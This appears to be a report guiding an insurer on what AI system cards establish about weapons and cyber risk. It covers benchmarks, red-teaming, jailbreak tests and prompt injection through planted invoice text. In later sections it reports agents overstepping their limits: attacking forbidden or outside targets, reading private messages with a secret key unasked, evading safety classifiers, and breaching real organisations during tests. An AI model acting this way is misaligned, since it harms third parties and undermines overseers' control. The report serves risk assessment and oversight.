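The model might have done better with more resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model. It puts the cost of the model's tokens at $50 and a specialist's pay at about $150 to $250 an hour. Anthropic also ran a longer version, with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, but the results can't be compared with the human scores because the model also received reports on eight earlier attempts.

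### Expert red-teaming

Benchmarks test steps separately, but an attack needs many steps to succeed in sequence. In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a whole scenario with the model and judge how much it helped. Anthropic asks them to rate this uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert.

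The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The chemistry findings rest mostly on those three opinions, since all the automated tests in the chapter concern biology. An insurer that writes "the provider tested for chemical and biological risk" would wrongly imply that the evidence is equally strong for both.

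Red-teaming can find errors that a benchmark would miss. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by an order of magnitude and doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught such errors, but others carried them into their plans. This is some reassurance about the risk from novices, who most need the model's help and are the least able to correct its errors.

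In another exercise, with a less comforting result, Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to develop a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were generalists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the plant pathologists' teams, and the best generalist team beat one of those teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The task was benign and there were only five teams, but the result suggests that the model can make up for much of a generalist's missing expertise.

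The main weakness of this method is that it depends on a few people's opinions. According to the LessWrong review, fewer than ten experts may have taken part. The participants also generally used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed. Anthropic suspects that this version was somewhat weaker at scientific reasoning than the released one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment. If it was weaker, the experts may have underrated the released model.

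### Uplift trials

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with similar people who have only other resources, such as a search engine. It is the most direct evidence of the four because it can separate the model's contribution from what people would have achieved without it. Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but every participant had the model in the human-run exercises whose results it describes.

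*Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the best-known laboratory trial, conducted in 2025 with 153 novices, some of whom were given access to language models. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people with access and five without.

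This trial is good evidence that a model with high benchmark scores doesn't automatically make novices competent in the laboratory. But it doesn't show that a 2026 model is safe, and an insurer shouldn't cite it as if it did. So few participants finished that a trial of this size would usually fail to detect even a doubling of the success rate. Participants also used models from mid-2025, and later models score higher on at least some relevant tests.

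SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. This may partly explain why the novices failed. Another possible explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by practice. Better models might not help much with that, but a newer model that makes fewer mistakes could still help novices more, and only a new trial would show by how much.

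A trial with novices also can't show whether a model helps trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

### The CB-1 and CB-2 judgements

The provider has to combine all this evidence and compare it with its threshold without a formula. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the benchmark and expert results together support the assessment that the model "may cross" CB-1, the threshold for known weapons.

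Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, despite its strong results on the RNA task. It gives four weaknesses as the reason:

- It rarely has ideas that reviewers consider new.
- It shows poor strategic judgement, for example by accepting a user's framing of a problem instead of challenging it.
- It sometimes misrepresents what published research found.
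- It gives estimates without hedging, and laboratory plans that ignore the stated constraints.

The argument is reasonable, and the LessWrong review agrees that the model is unlikely to cross CB-2. But the conclusion depends mostly, and according to the review too heavily, on the red-teamers' impressions. Anthropic also describes the last two weaknesses as additional ones that red-teaming revealed. They may well be disqualifying, but Anthropic appears to have identified them as reasons only after seeing the results, which makes them less convincing than criteria set in advance.

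Anthropic's confidence has varied between cards. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports performance similar to Mythos 5.1 on novel weapons and much the same weaknesses, such as sometimes misrepresenting research because it relied on the abstracts of papers. All four models are labelled "not CB-2", so a file that records only the label omits the warning in the June card.

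The definition of the threshold can change too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, shows that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and is now about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, since a model could give such a team a lot of help without replacing a leading specialist. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also list an updated threshold for novel weapons. The insurer should copy the definition into its file along with the result.

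### Three conclusions that look alike

A provider can conclude that a model crosses a threshold, that it might and will be treated as if it does, or that it doesn't. Readers often confuse the first two, partly because providers do. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the chapter itself, which is the better source for a risk file, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the capability.

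| Provider's conclusion | Example | What the company may write | What it should not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crosses the threshold | The summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card on CB-1, read alone | "The provider concluded that the model has this capability", with the definition, version and date | That the company's own product gives this help |
| The model may cross it, so the provider treats it as crossed | Opus 5.5 and CB-1 | "The provider did not establish that the model has this capability, but applies the safeguards that the capability would require" | "The provider found that the model can help make weapons", or "there is no evidence that it can" |
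| The model does not cross it | Opus 5.5 and CB-2 | "The provider judged that the model falls short of this threshold", with its reasons and stated confidence | "The model cannot help with weapons", or "CBRN risk is low" |

A precautionary classification lets the provider put safeguards in place without waiting for a trial that might take months and still be inconclusive. But the provider then has less reason to find out whether the model has the capability. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has passed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. The insurer therefore shouldn't expect a later card to settle the question for Opus 5.5, but it can plan as though the model had the capability, as Anthropic does.

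A "not crossed" conclusion can also rest on very different amounts of testing. Anthropic had experts work with Opus 5.5 but not with Claude Haiku 5.5, which it judged partly from the results of more capable models. This is usually sensible, but a weaker model can still do better at some tasks. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, although it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. A file on Haiku 5.5 should record that Anthropic inferred this conclusion partly from other models' results.

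A reader can't infer the provider's conclusion about CBRN risk from the safeguards it chose. Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 is below the CB-2 threshold, but it restricts access to some biology research through the model more tightly than CB-1 requires. A reader who saw only the restrictions might assume that the model had crossed CB-2.

### How much the cards disclose

A company can judge a provider's reasoning only if the provider explains what it did. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is a checklist that includes how many questions a test has, which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active, and how experts scored. It rates the quality of the reporting, not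 of the tests, so a useless test could still get full marks if the provider described it carefully.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three settled the disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. At least one card met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and eight of those in full. But even on its best-reported test, the o3 card met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 card 11 of 23 and the Gemini card 5 of 19.

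No card met the other seven criteria. None printed an example question, and none described elicitation in full, so readers couldn't tell whether better prompts or more computing time would have raised the scores. No card gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusion. A provider that says a model is below a threshold should tell readers which results would have led it to say the opposite, because otherwise it could explain away almost any score. Reed and colleagues accept that a holistic judgement is hard to specify in advance, and suggest that providers publish an indicative set of results without binding themselves to it.

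The study covers only three cards, all now more than a year old, and one kind of weapons risk. It examines benchmarks but not red-teaming or uplift trials. An insurer can use its checklist, but shouldn't apply its scores to a current card.

The Mythos 5.1 card does better on several of these points. For the RNA task, it gives the time limit, the number of tokens and attempts, and the results of individual runs, and it explains who the human participants were. It also states in advance which score on each benchmark Anthropic would consider notable. For details of the older virology tests, though, it refers readers to previous cards.

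Two of the gaps from 2025 remain. The chapter contains no example question, and Anthropic doesn't say what combination of results would have put the model at CB-2. As a rough test, a company could check whether Anthropic still reports the four weaknesses in each new card. But Anthropic doesn't say how much the model's ideas or judgement would have to improve to reach CB-2.

The chapter is also inconsistent about which model Anthropic tested. Near the beginning, Anthropic writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final version. Two pages later, it explains that several scores come from the earlier version without safety training, because refusals had lowered the results, but it doesn't mark which ones. The insurer therefore can't be certain that a figure it quotes from the virology tests describes the released model.

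OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 contains new biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one of them, Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the questions are unlikely to be in the training data, but the test is small. OpenAI calls it exploratory. A company can mention such a test as background, but it shouldn't present the score as the basis for a threshold decision.

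### Radiological and nuclear risk

Anthropic's CB thresholds don't cover radiological or nuclear weapons, and the table of contents of its September card lists no section on them. A missing section could mean that the provider didn't test for the risk, that it tested and withheld the results, or that it considers the risk small.

The company also can't fill the gap by extending the biology results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report an unusually large study, led by Amazon, that covered all four CBRN categories. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for fictional scenarios. Some used only a search engine, others had a pre-release model from the start, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing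 which had involved the model.

The researchers defined "material" uplift beforehand as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least cause for concern, so a company that had seen only the biology result would have missed the one area where the model clearly helped.

The study also shows that a high rating from experts doesn't prove uplift. In chemistry, specialists rated 69% of the assisted plans as reflecting expert-level instruction or better, the highest share of the four. Yet the assisted chemistry plans were not materially better than those of people with a search engine.

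These results describe one unnamed model before its developer added protections. After further training and changes to the content filter, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out the plans, so their chances of success are estimates. The nuclear scenario involved smuggling nuclear material, not building a bomb. The results don't show that Claude or GPT-6 Astra gives radiological help, but they are a good reason not to write "CBRN: assessed by provider" when the provider reports on only two of the four risk areas.

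For radiological and nuclear risk, the insurer should write "not reported in the cited card" and then check what the provider publishes under California's SB 53. Anthropic describes how it complies with that law in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

### What providers withhold, and whether they should

Providers leave out some details on purpose. A full set of test questions about weapons would show readers which steps matter, and the correct answers would be more dangerous. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test if they end up in the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues add that elicitation methods may help attackers or have commercial value.

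These are good reasons to withhold most test questions and the attack scenarios that experts develop, but they are weaker for other details. The number of experts, the model version and the refusal rate would be of little use to an attacker, and they strongly affect how much a reader should trust the result. An example question can also be safe to publish if the provider removes the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological risk.

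Secrecy also makes it easier to present weak evidence as strong. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies in other industries that concealed or distorted safety evidence, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's handling of data on its painkiller Vioxx. They don't accuse AI companies of doing the same. They propose that a provider show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. A provider gets credit on the checklist for withheld information if such a statement exists.

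This seems the right compromise for a company like the insurer, which mainly needs assurance that somebody competent has seen the material and agrees that it supports the conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, the LessWrong review found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to check its chemical and biological conclusions. Outside organisations built some of the tests and graded some of the answers, but that isn't the same as reviewing Anthropic's conclusions. The insurer should therefore record that Anthropic withheld details and that the insurer found no public statement from an independent reviewer.

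## What a system card establishes about cyber risk

The bank's questionnaire may have only one line on cyberattacks, but that line covers two risks. The first is misuse, where a malicious user gets the claims assistant's model to help attack another organisation. The second is unauthorised action, where the assistant, working as an agent with the insurer's passwords and permissions, does something nobody allowed. This can happen even without a malicious user. OpenAI designed its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra around the same two risks.

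Companies often cite a system card's cyber chapter as evidence on both misuse and unauthorised action by the model, although most of its results concern misuse. The evidence on unauthorised action is mostly in the alignment chapter, which a compliance officer who searches the card for "cyber" could easily miss.

| Kind of test | Evidence on misuse | Evidence on unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
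| Hacking challenges, exploit benchmarks, simulated networks | What an attacker could get from the model if the safeguards failed | How much damage an agent could do, but not whether it would |
| Jailbreak and classifier tests | How hard the safeguards are to get around | Very little |
| Simulated office work, planted temptations | Very little | How often the agent oversteps under test conditions |
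| Prompt injection tests | Very little | How often an outsider's text can redirect the agent |

Hacking ability matters for both questions because an agent that can break into systems can do more damage if it oversteps. But an agent can overstep without hacking anything. For example, if the insurer lets its assistant approve payments, the assistant can make an unauthorised payment with the permissions it already has.

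### Isolated challenges

The simplest hacking test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a set of these to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

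These challenges are easy to score and repeat, but each tests a narrow skill, and a real attack can require dozens of steps across several machines.

Many of the challenges are also now too easy for the strongest models. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag set, and Anthropic has dropped the CyberGym benchmark, because the best models score at or near the maximum. A low score on such a test is still informative, but readers can infer little from a high score about the limits of a model's ability.

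A model may fail a task only because its token budget was too small. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares them over time, and says this understates what they can do. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A model-risk file that recorded the capped result as "the model could not complete the hardest tasks" would therefore be wrong.

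### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Exploit benchmarks give the model a known flaw and measure how far it gets towards a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. With safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 2 for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 132 for Claude Mythos 5.

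GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, because the flaws are public and Astra may have seen them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

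An insurer choosing between providers can't directly compare Astra's 100% with the 70% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, because the companies tested their models differently. OpenAI counts the best progress on each flaw across five attempts, while Anthropic uses a random three of its five, which gives its model fewer chances to score. Anthropic also limited the number of turns in each attempt. Scores on ExploitGym, a larger benchmark with 869 flaws, are also hard to compare because Anthropic gave its models two or six hours per flaw, whereas OpenAI limited tokens and set no time limit. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's ExploitGym score as 42.4%, which is hard to interpret without knowing the token limit.

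Exploit benchmarks also leave out much of what protects a real target. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of 250 attempts. But the model started from crashes that another Claude model had found, Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version, and the test ran without the browser's process sandbox. The result is useful for comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which scored 88.4%, but it doesn't show how often Opus 5 could break into an up-to-date Firefox.

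Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also different abilities. On a test with about 830 entry points into open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of them and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 produced only 4 complete exploits, while Mythos 5 produced 13. The insurer should record the abilities separately, because defenders also need to find flaws, and providers often allow that while blocking exploitation.

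### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Its second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. The table shows results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during its development.

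| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Finished in 6 of 10 | Finished in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Claude Opus 5, early checkpoint | Finished in 8 of 10 | Not finished |

Both Mythos Preview results are correct, but a file that cites either one without naming the checkpoint is ambiguous. AISI says later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, so a partner that cited AISI's first report would have understated the cyber capabilities of the model it was using. For Opus 5, AISI tested an early checkpoint, and the released model may perform better or worse.

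The choice of checkpoint also affects the argument over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 matches the first Mythos Preview checkpoint but not the newer one.

Ten attempts is a small sample. A model that finishes 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. The results on "Cooling Tower" are further evidence of a real improvement, because the newer checkpoint finished that range and no earlier model had.

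The token budget also affects these results. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that more would have helped. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, which means many of its failed attempts got far into the network. An attacker with more money, or with a person to help at difficult points, might have finished some of those attempts.

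Other features of the ranges make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alerts doesn't count against the agent. The agent also starts inside the network with a defined objective, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or break in. Because some limitations raise the model's score and others lower it, the insurer can't treat 8 out of 10 as an upper or lower limit on the chance of a successful attack.

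AISI has started to add defences to its ranges. A newer one, "Doing Life", has antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections, but still no human defenders. No model has finished it, although Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best attempt. AISI concludes that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them. It draws no strong conclusion about industrial systems. Failure on "Cooling Tower" is weak evidence that those systems are safe, because a model can fail before it reaches the industrial part of the range. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint, for example, got stuck on the ordinary IT part.

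In its risk file, the bank could write, "AISI tested an early checkpoint of Opus 5, which finished a simulated attack on an undefended company network in 8 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt." This is longer than "AISI found strong cyber capabilities", but the bank can see what AISI did.

### What "Critical" says about Astra

OpenAI's summary of its Critical finding for Astra follows the first of the two conditions in its framework, which covers exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention.

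The most direct evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it, but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke through the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

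The outside results are more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra. Overall, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

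OpenAI's published evidence doesn't clearly meet every part of its definition. It describes two hardened targets in detail, while the definition requires "many", and Irregular's strictest tests had the opposite result. The results could differ because each team defines "hardened" differently, or because of how much time and compute Astra had. The designation still seems a reasonable basis for safeguards, for the same reason that a precautionary rating is reasonable in biology.

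The designation describes the underlying model, with suitable tools and access. An ordinary customer gets that model behind refusals, monitoring and classifiers, whose coverage can vary with the access route. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed certain security tasks under its standard safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
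|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The model is designated "Critical" in both columns. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking tasks. If the insurer uses standard access, it can say its version is far less likely to write exploits than the designation suggests, provided the safeguards hold.

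OpenAI's evidence that its safeguards will work is fairly good but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts without help from the classifiers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tested the model together with its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. It expects that some jailbreaks will still defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request.

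The designation doesn't cover the rest of the model family either. OpenAI treats the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High for cyber and gives them the safeguards it designed for the GPT-5.6 models. An insurer that uses GPT-6 Sol therefore can't cite Astra's safeguards. It should also take care not to confuse its model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears throughout the card as a comparison.

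### A model with no cyber training

Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill probably comes from general improvements. This explains where the skill came from, but it isn't evidence that the skill is small. Opus 5 finished "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. In its own cyber tests, AISI judged the model similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic places Opus 5 below Mythos 5, mainly because it is worse at developing exploits. Both assessments can be right, because AISI's ranges contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model can get through them without being especially good at writing exploits for a modern browser. An insurer should give more weight to the ranges if it is worried about attacks on small firms, and to the exploit benchmarks if it is worried about attacks on widely used software.

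If hacking ability improves along with general ability, without dedicated training, the insurer should expect the next model to be better at hacking even if the provider never mentions it as a goal. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. An upgrade that the insurer made only to process claims faster can therefore make its cyber entry outdated.

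Opus 5's card contains no cyber rating comparable to OpenAI's High or Critical. The absence of a "Critical" label doesn't mean that Anthropic tested the model against an equivalent threshold and found that it fell below it. If a bank asks for "the model's cyber rating", an OpenAI customer can provide one, but the insurer may have to explain why it can't do so for Opus 5.

The insurer can report how Opus 5's safeguards work and how well they held up in testing. Anthropic allows every user to look for flaws in source code, because programmers need to do this, but blocks searching compiled programs for flaws, which attackers do more often. Three outside companies tried to defeat the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the sample tasks, using a technique that Anthropic doesn't expect to generalise readily. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and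 Gray Swan's automated attacker failed with 150 attempts per task. These results are encouraging, but a determined attacker could spend far more than 100 hours.

### Whether an agent oversteps

The hacking scores don't measure whether a model stays within its instructions when it could break them. OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces are more relevant to an assistant with access to the insurer's systems. In these tests, Astra used email, messaging, sales and project-management software on tasks that had confusing instructions and complicated permissions, but that could each be completed safely.

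Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. The policy reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but had almost no effect on its data leaks. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the insurer shouldn't estimate its own unwanted outcomes by multiplying its number of claims by 3%. OpenAI supplied the policy in the agent's instructions. The insurer writes its own instructions, so it should check whether they include such a policy.

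OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object to them. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret key to read Slack messages without asking permission. The bank should worry about this kind of behaviour, which did not require Critical-level hacking ability.

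An outsider can also use prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a repair invoice, to make an agent overstep. Gray Swan estimated that attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27% against Sol. Some outsiders could submit 15 invoices, so the insurer should quote the number of attempts along with the rate.

The results differ most when a test gives the model a chance to attack something outside its assignment. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI published a version of this comparison on Astra's launch page, with 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

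AISI got a less reassuring result from its own simulation, in which a model that had already failed a hard security challenge appeared to have internet access that nobody had mentioned. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits. OpenAI published these figures in the system card, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings. Socket has an interest in the subject because it sells security software, but anyone who read only the launch page would have seen the result of zero and missed AISI's 60.

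The gap may exist because the two tests offered different opportunities to overstep. OpenAI planted a forbidden target near the assigned one, while AISI simulated internet access that the instructions didn't mention. The card gives AISI's figures only for Astra, so they don't show whether Astra oversteps more or less often than Sol in AISI's test. But the insurer shouldn't write that Astra stays within its limits based on OpenAI's test alone.

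One weakness of AISI's result is that Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. If Astra attacked only because it knew that nothing was real, the result would be much less worrying. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from another developer acted outside their limits after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were simulated. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

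The drop from 60 runs to 2 is probably the most useful result for the insurer, because it suggests that clear limits can make a large difference. The scenario was a hacking exercise, so the figures don't transfer to claims handling, but writing down what the assistant may not touch takes very little effort.

### The 2026 incidents

Several times in 2026, agents under test reached real systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. AISI also identified 19 events outside the agents' intended limits in a test with live internet access and the cyber classifiers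 off. OpenAI says that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. A commentator in SecurityBrief UK notes that the attack in AISI's incident report failed because a person spotted the bad code and refused it.

All of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, so the agents were told to attack something. A claims assistant has no such instructions, so the insurer can reasonably treat an incident on this scale as unlikely in its own product. But the underlying behaviour, bypassing an obstacle without permission, also appeared in OpenAI's ordinary coding tasks.

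A customer who had read the system cards before the Hugging Face incident would have had only a partial warning. OpenAI's earlier cards graded misaligned behaviour by severity, so customers could have known that its agents sometimes overstep. But OpenAI developed the test with the forbidden target only after the incident. The 55.4% result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have been the clearest warning, didn't exist when customers first adopted that model.

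Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on July 24, six days before it disclosed the breaches. The card's summary reports that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, a rate Anthropic calls comparable to that of Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the breaches. The summary doesn't mention the breaches and rates the overall risk from misalignment as "very low".

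That rate comes from monitoring everyday work and may well be accurate for internal use. The breaches occurred in hacking tests, however, and a low rate is little guide to how bad the worst case could be. An insurer that copied "fewer than 0.01%" into its file in July would have had a poor idea of the possible consequences, even though the figure was correct.

With Astra, OpenAI extended a monitoring system like its internal one to customers. The system reads an agent's reasoning and actions, looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before the system intervenes. OpenAI doesn't apply it to Astra in an older interface, the Chat Completions API, and can't automatically pause some requests in the newer one. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams, but the insurer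 has to set this up.

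## Who did the testing, and how far it can be checked

The bank may give more weight to a cyber entry that cites AISI or METR than to one that cites only OpenAI. How much more depends on the terms those testers worked under. Even in the most open arrangements of 2026, the provider supplied the model and kept some control over what outsiders could see or publish. Readers can seldom repeat the tests, so the insurer's file should record what the provider and the testers each controlled.

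### Degrees of independence

A tester can be independent of a provider in some ways but not others. A government institute, for example, doesn't need a provider's money but does need its permission to test an unreleased model. It helps to ask who chose what to test, who paid, who held the model, who set the time, and who controlled publication. The table applies these questions to five kinds of test, roughly from least to most independent.

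| Kind of test | Example | Scope | Payment | Model and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own test | Anthropic's virology benchmarks for Claude Mythos 5.1 | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Contractor's test, reported by the provider | Trajectory Labs' attempts to defeat the safeguards of Claude Opus 5 | Mostly the provider | Usually the provider | Provider | Provider |
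| Government institute's test, summarised in the card | AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra | The institute, within the access it gets | Government | Provider | The provider writes the card, but the institute may also publish |
| Outside report, published in full | Irregular's own report on Astra | Tester and provider agree it | Varies | Provider, if the model is unreleased | The tester, within any limits in the contract |
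| Audit against a stated standard | No established example | The standard | Usually the audited company | The company, with a duty to give access | The standard or the law |

The file will often have gaps in these columns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside testing as governed by confidential, separately negotiated contracts whose terms on scope, access and publication rarely become public. It concludes that auditing, which it defines as involving deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist in January 2026. The closest case it mentions is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

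Payment is the most familiar conflict of interest. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that an evaluator may be compromised if it takes money from the providers it tests or sells them other services. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. But even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because it needs the provider's goodwill to get access to the next model.

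### What outsiders did for three releases

For Claude Opus 5, AISI tested the model on its own simulated networks, and three outside companies attacked the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about six times as long as 10a Labs, a difference that is lost if the insurer reports only the number of companies. Anthropic published the hours, so the insurer can quote them.

The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra covered separate subjects. Irregular measured hacking ability, AISI looked for attacks outside the assignment, and four companies tried to defeat the safeguards. The system card includes AISI's unfavourable result, which is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't leave out every outside finding it dislikes.

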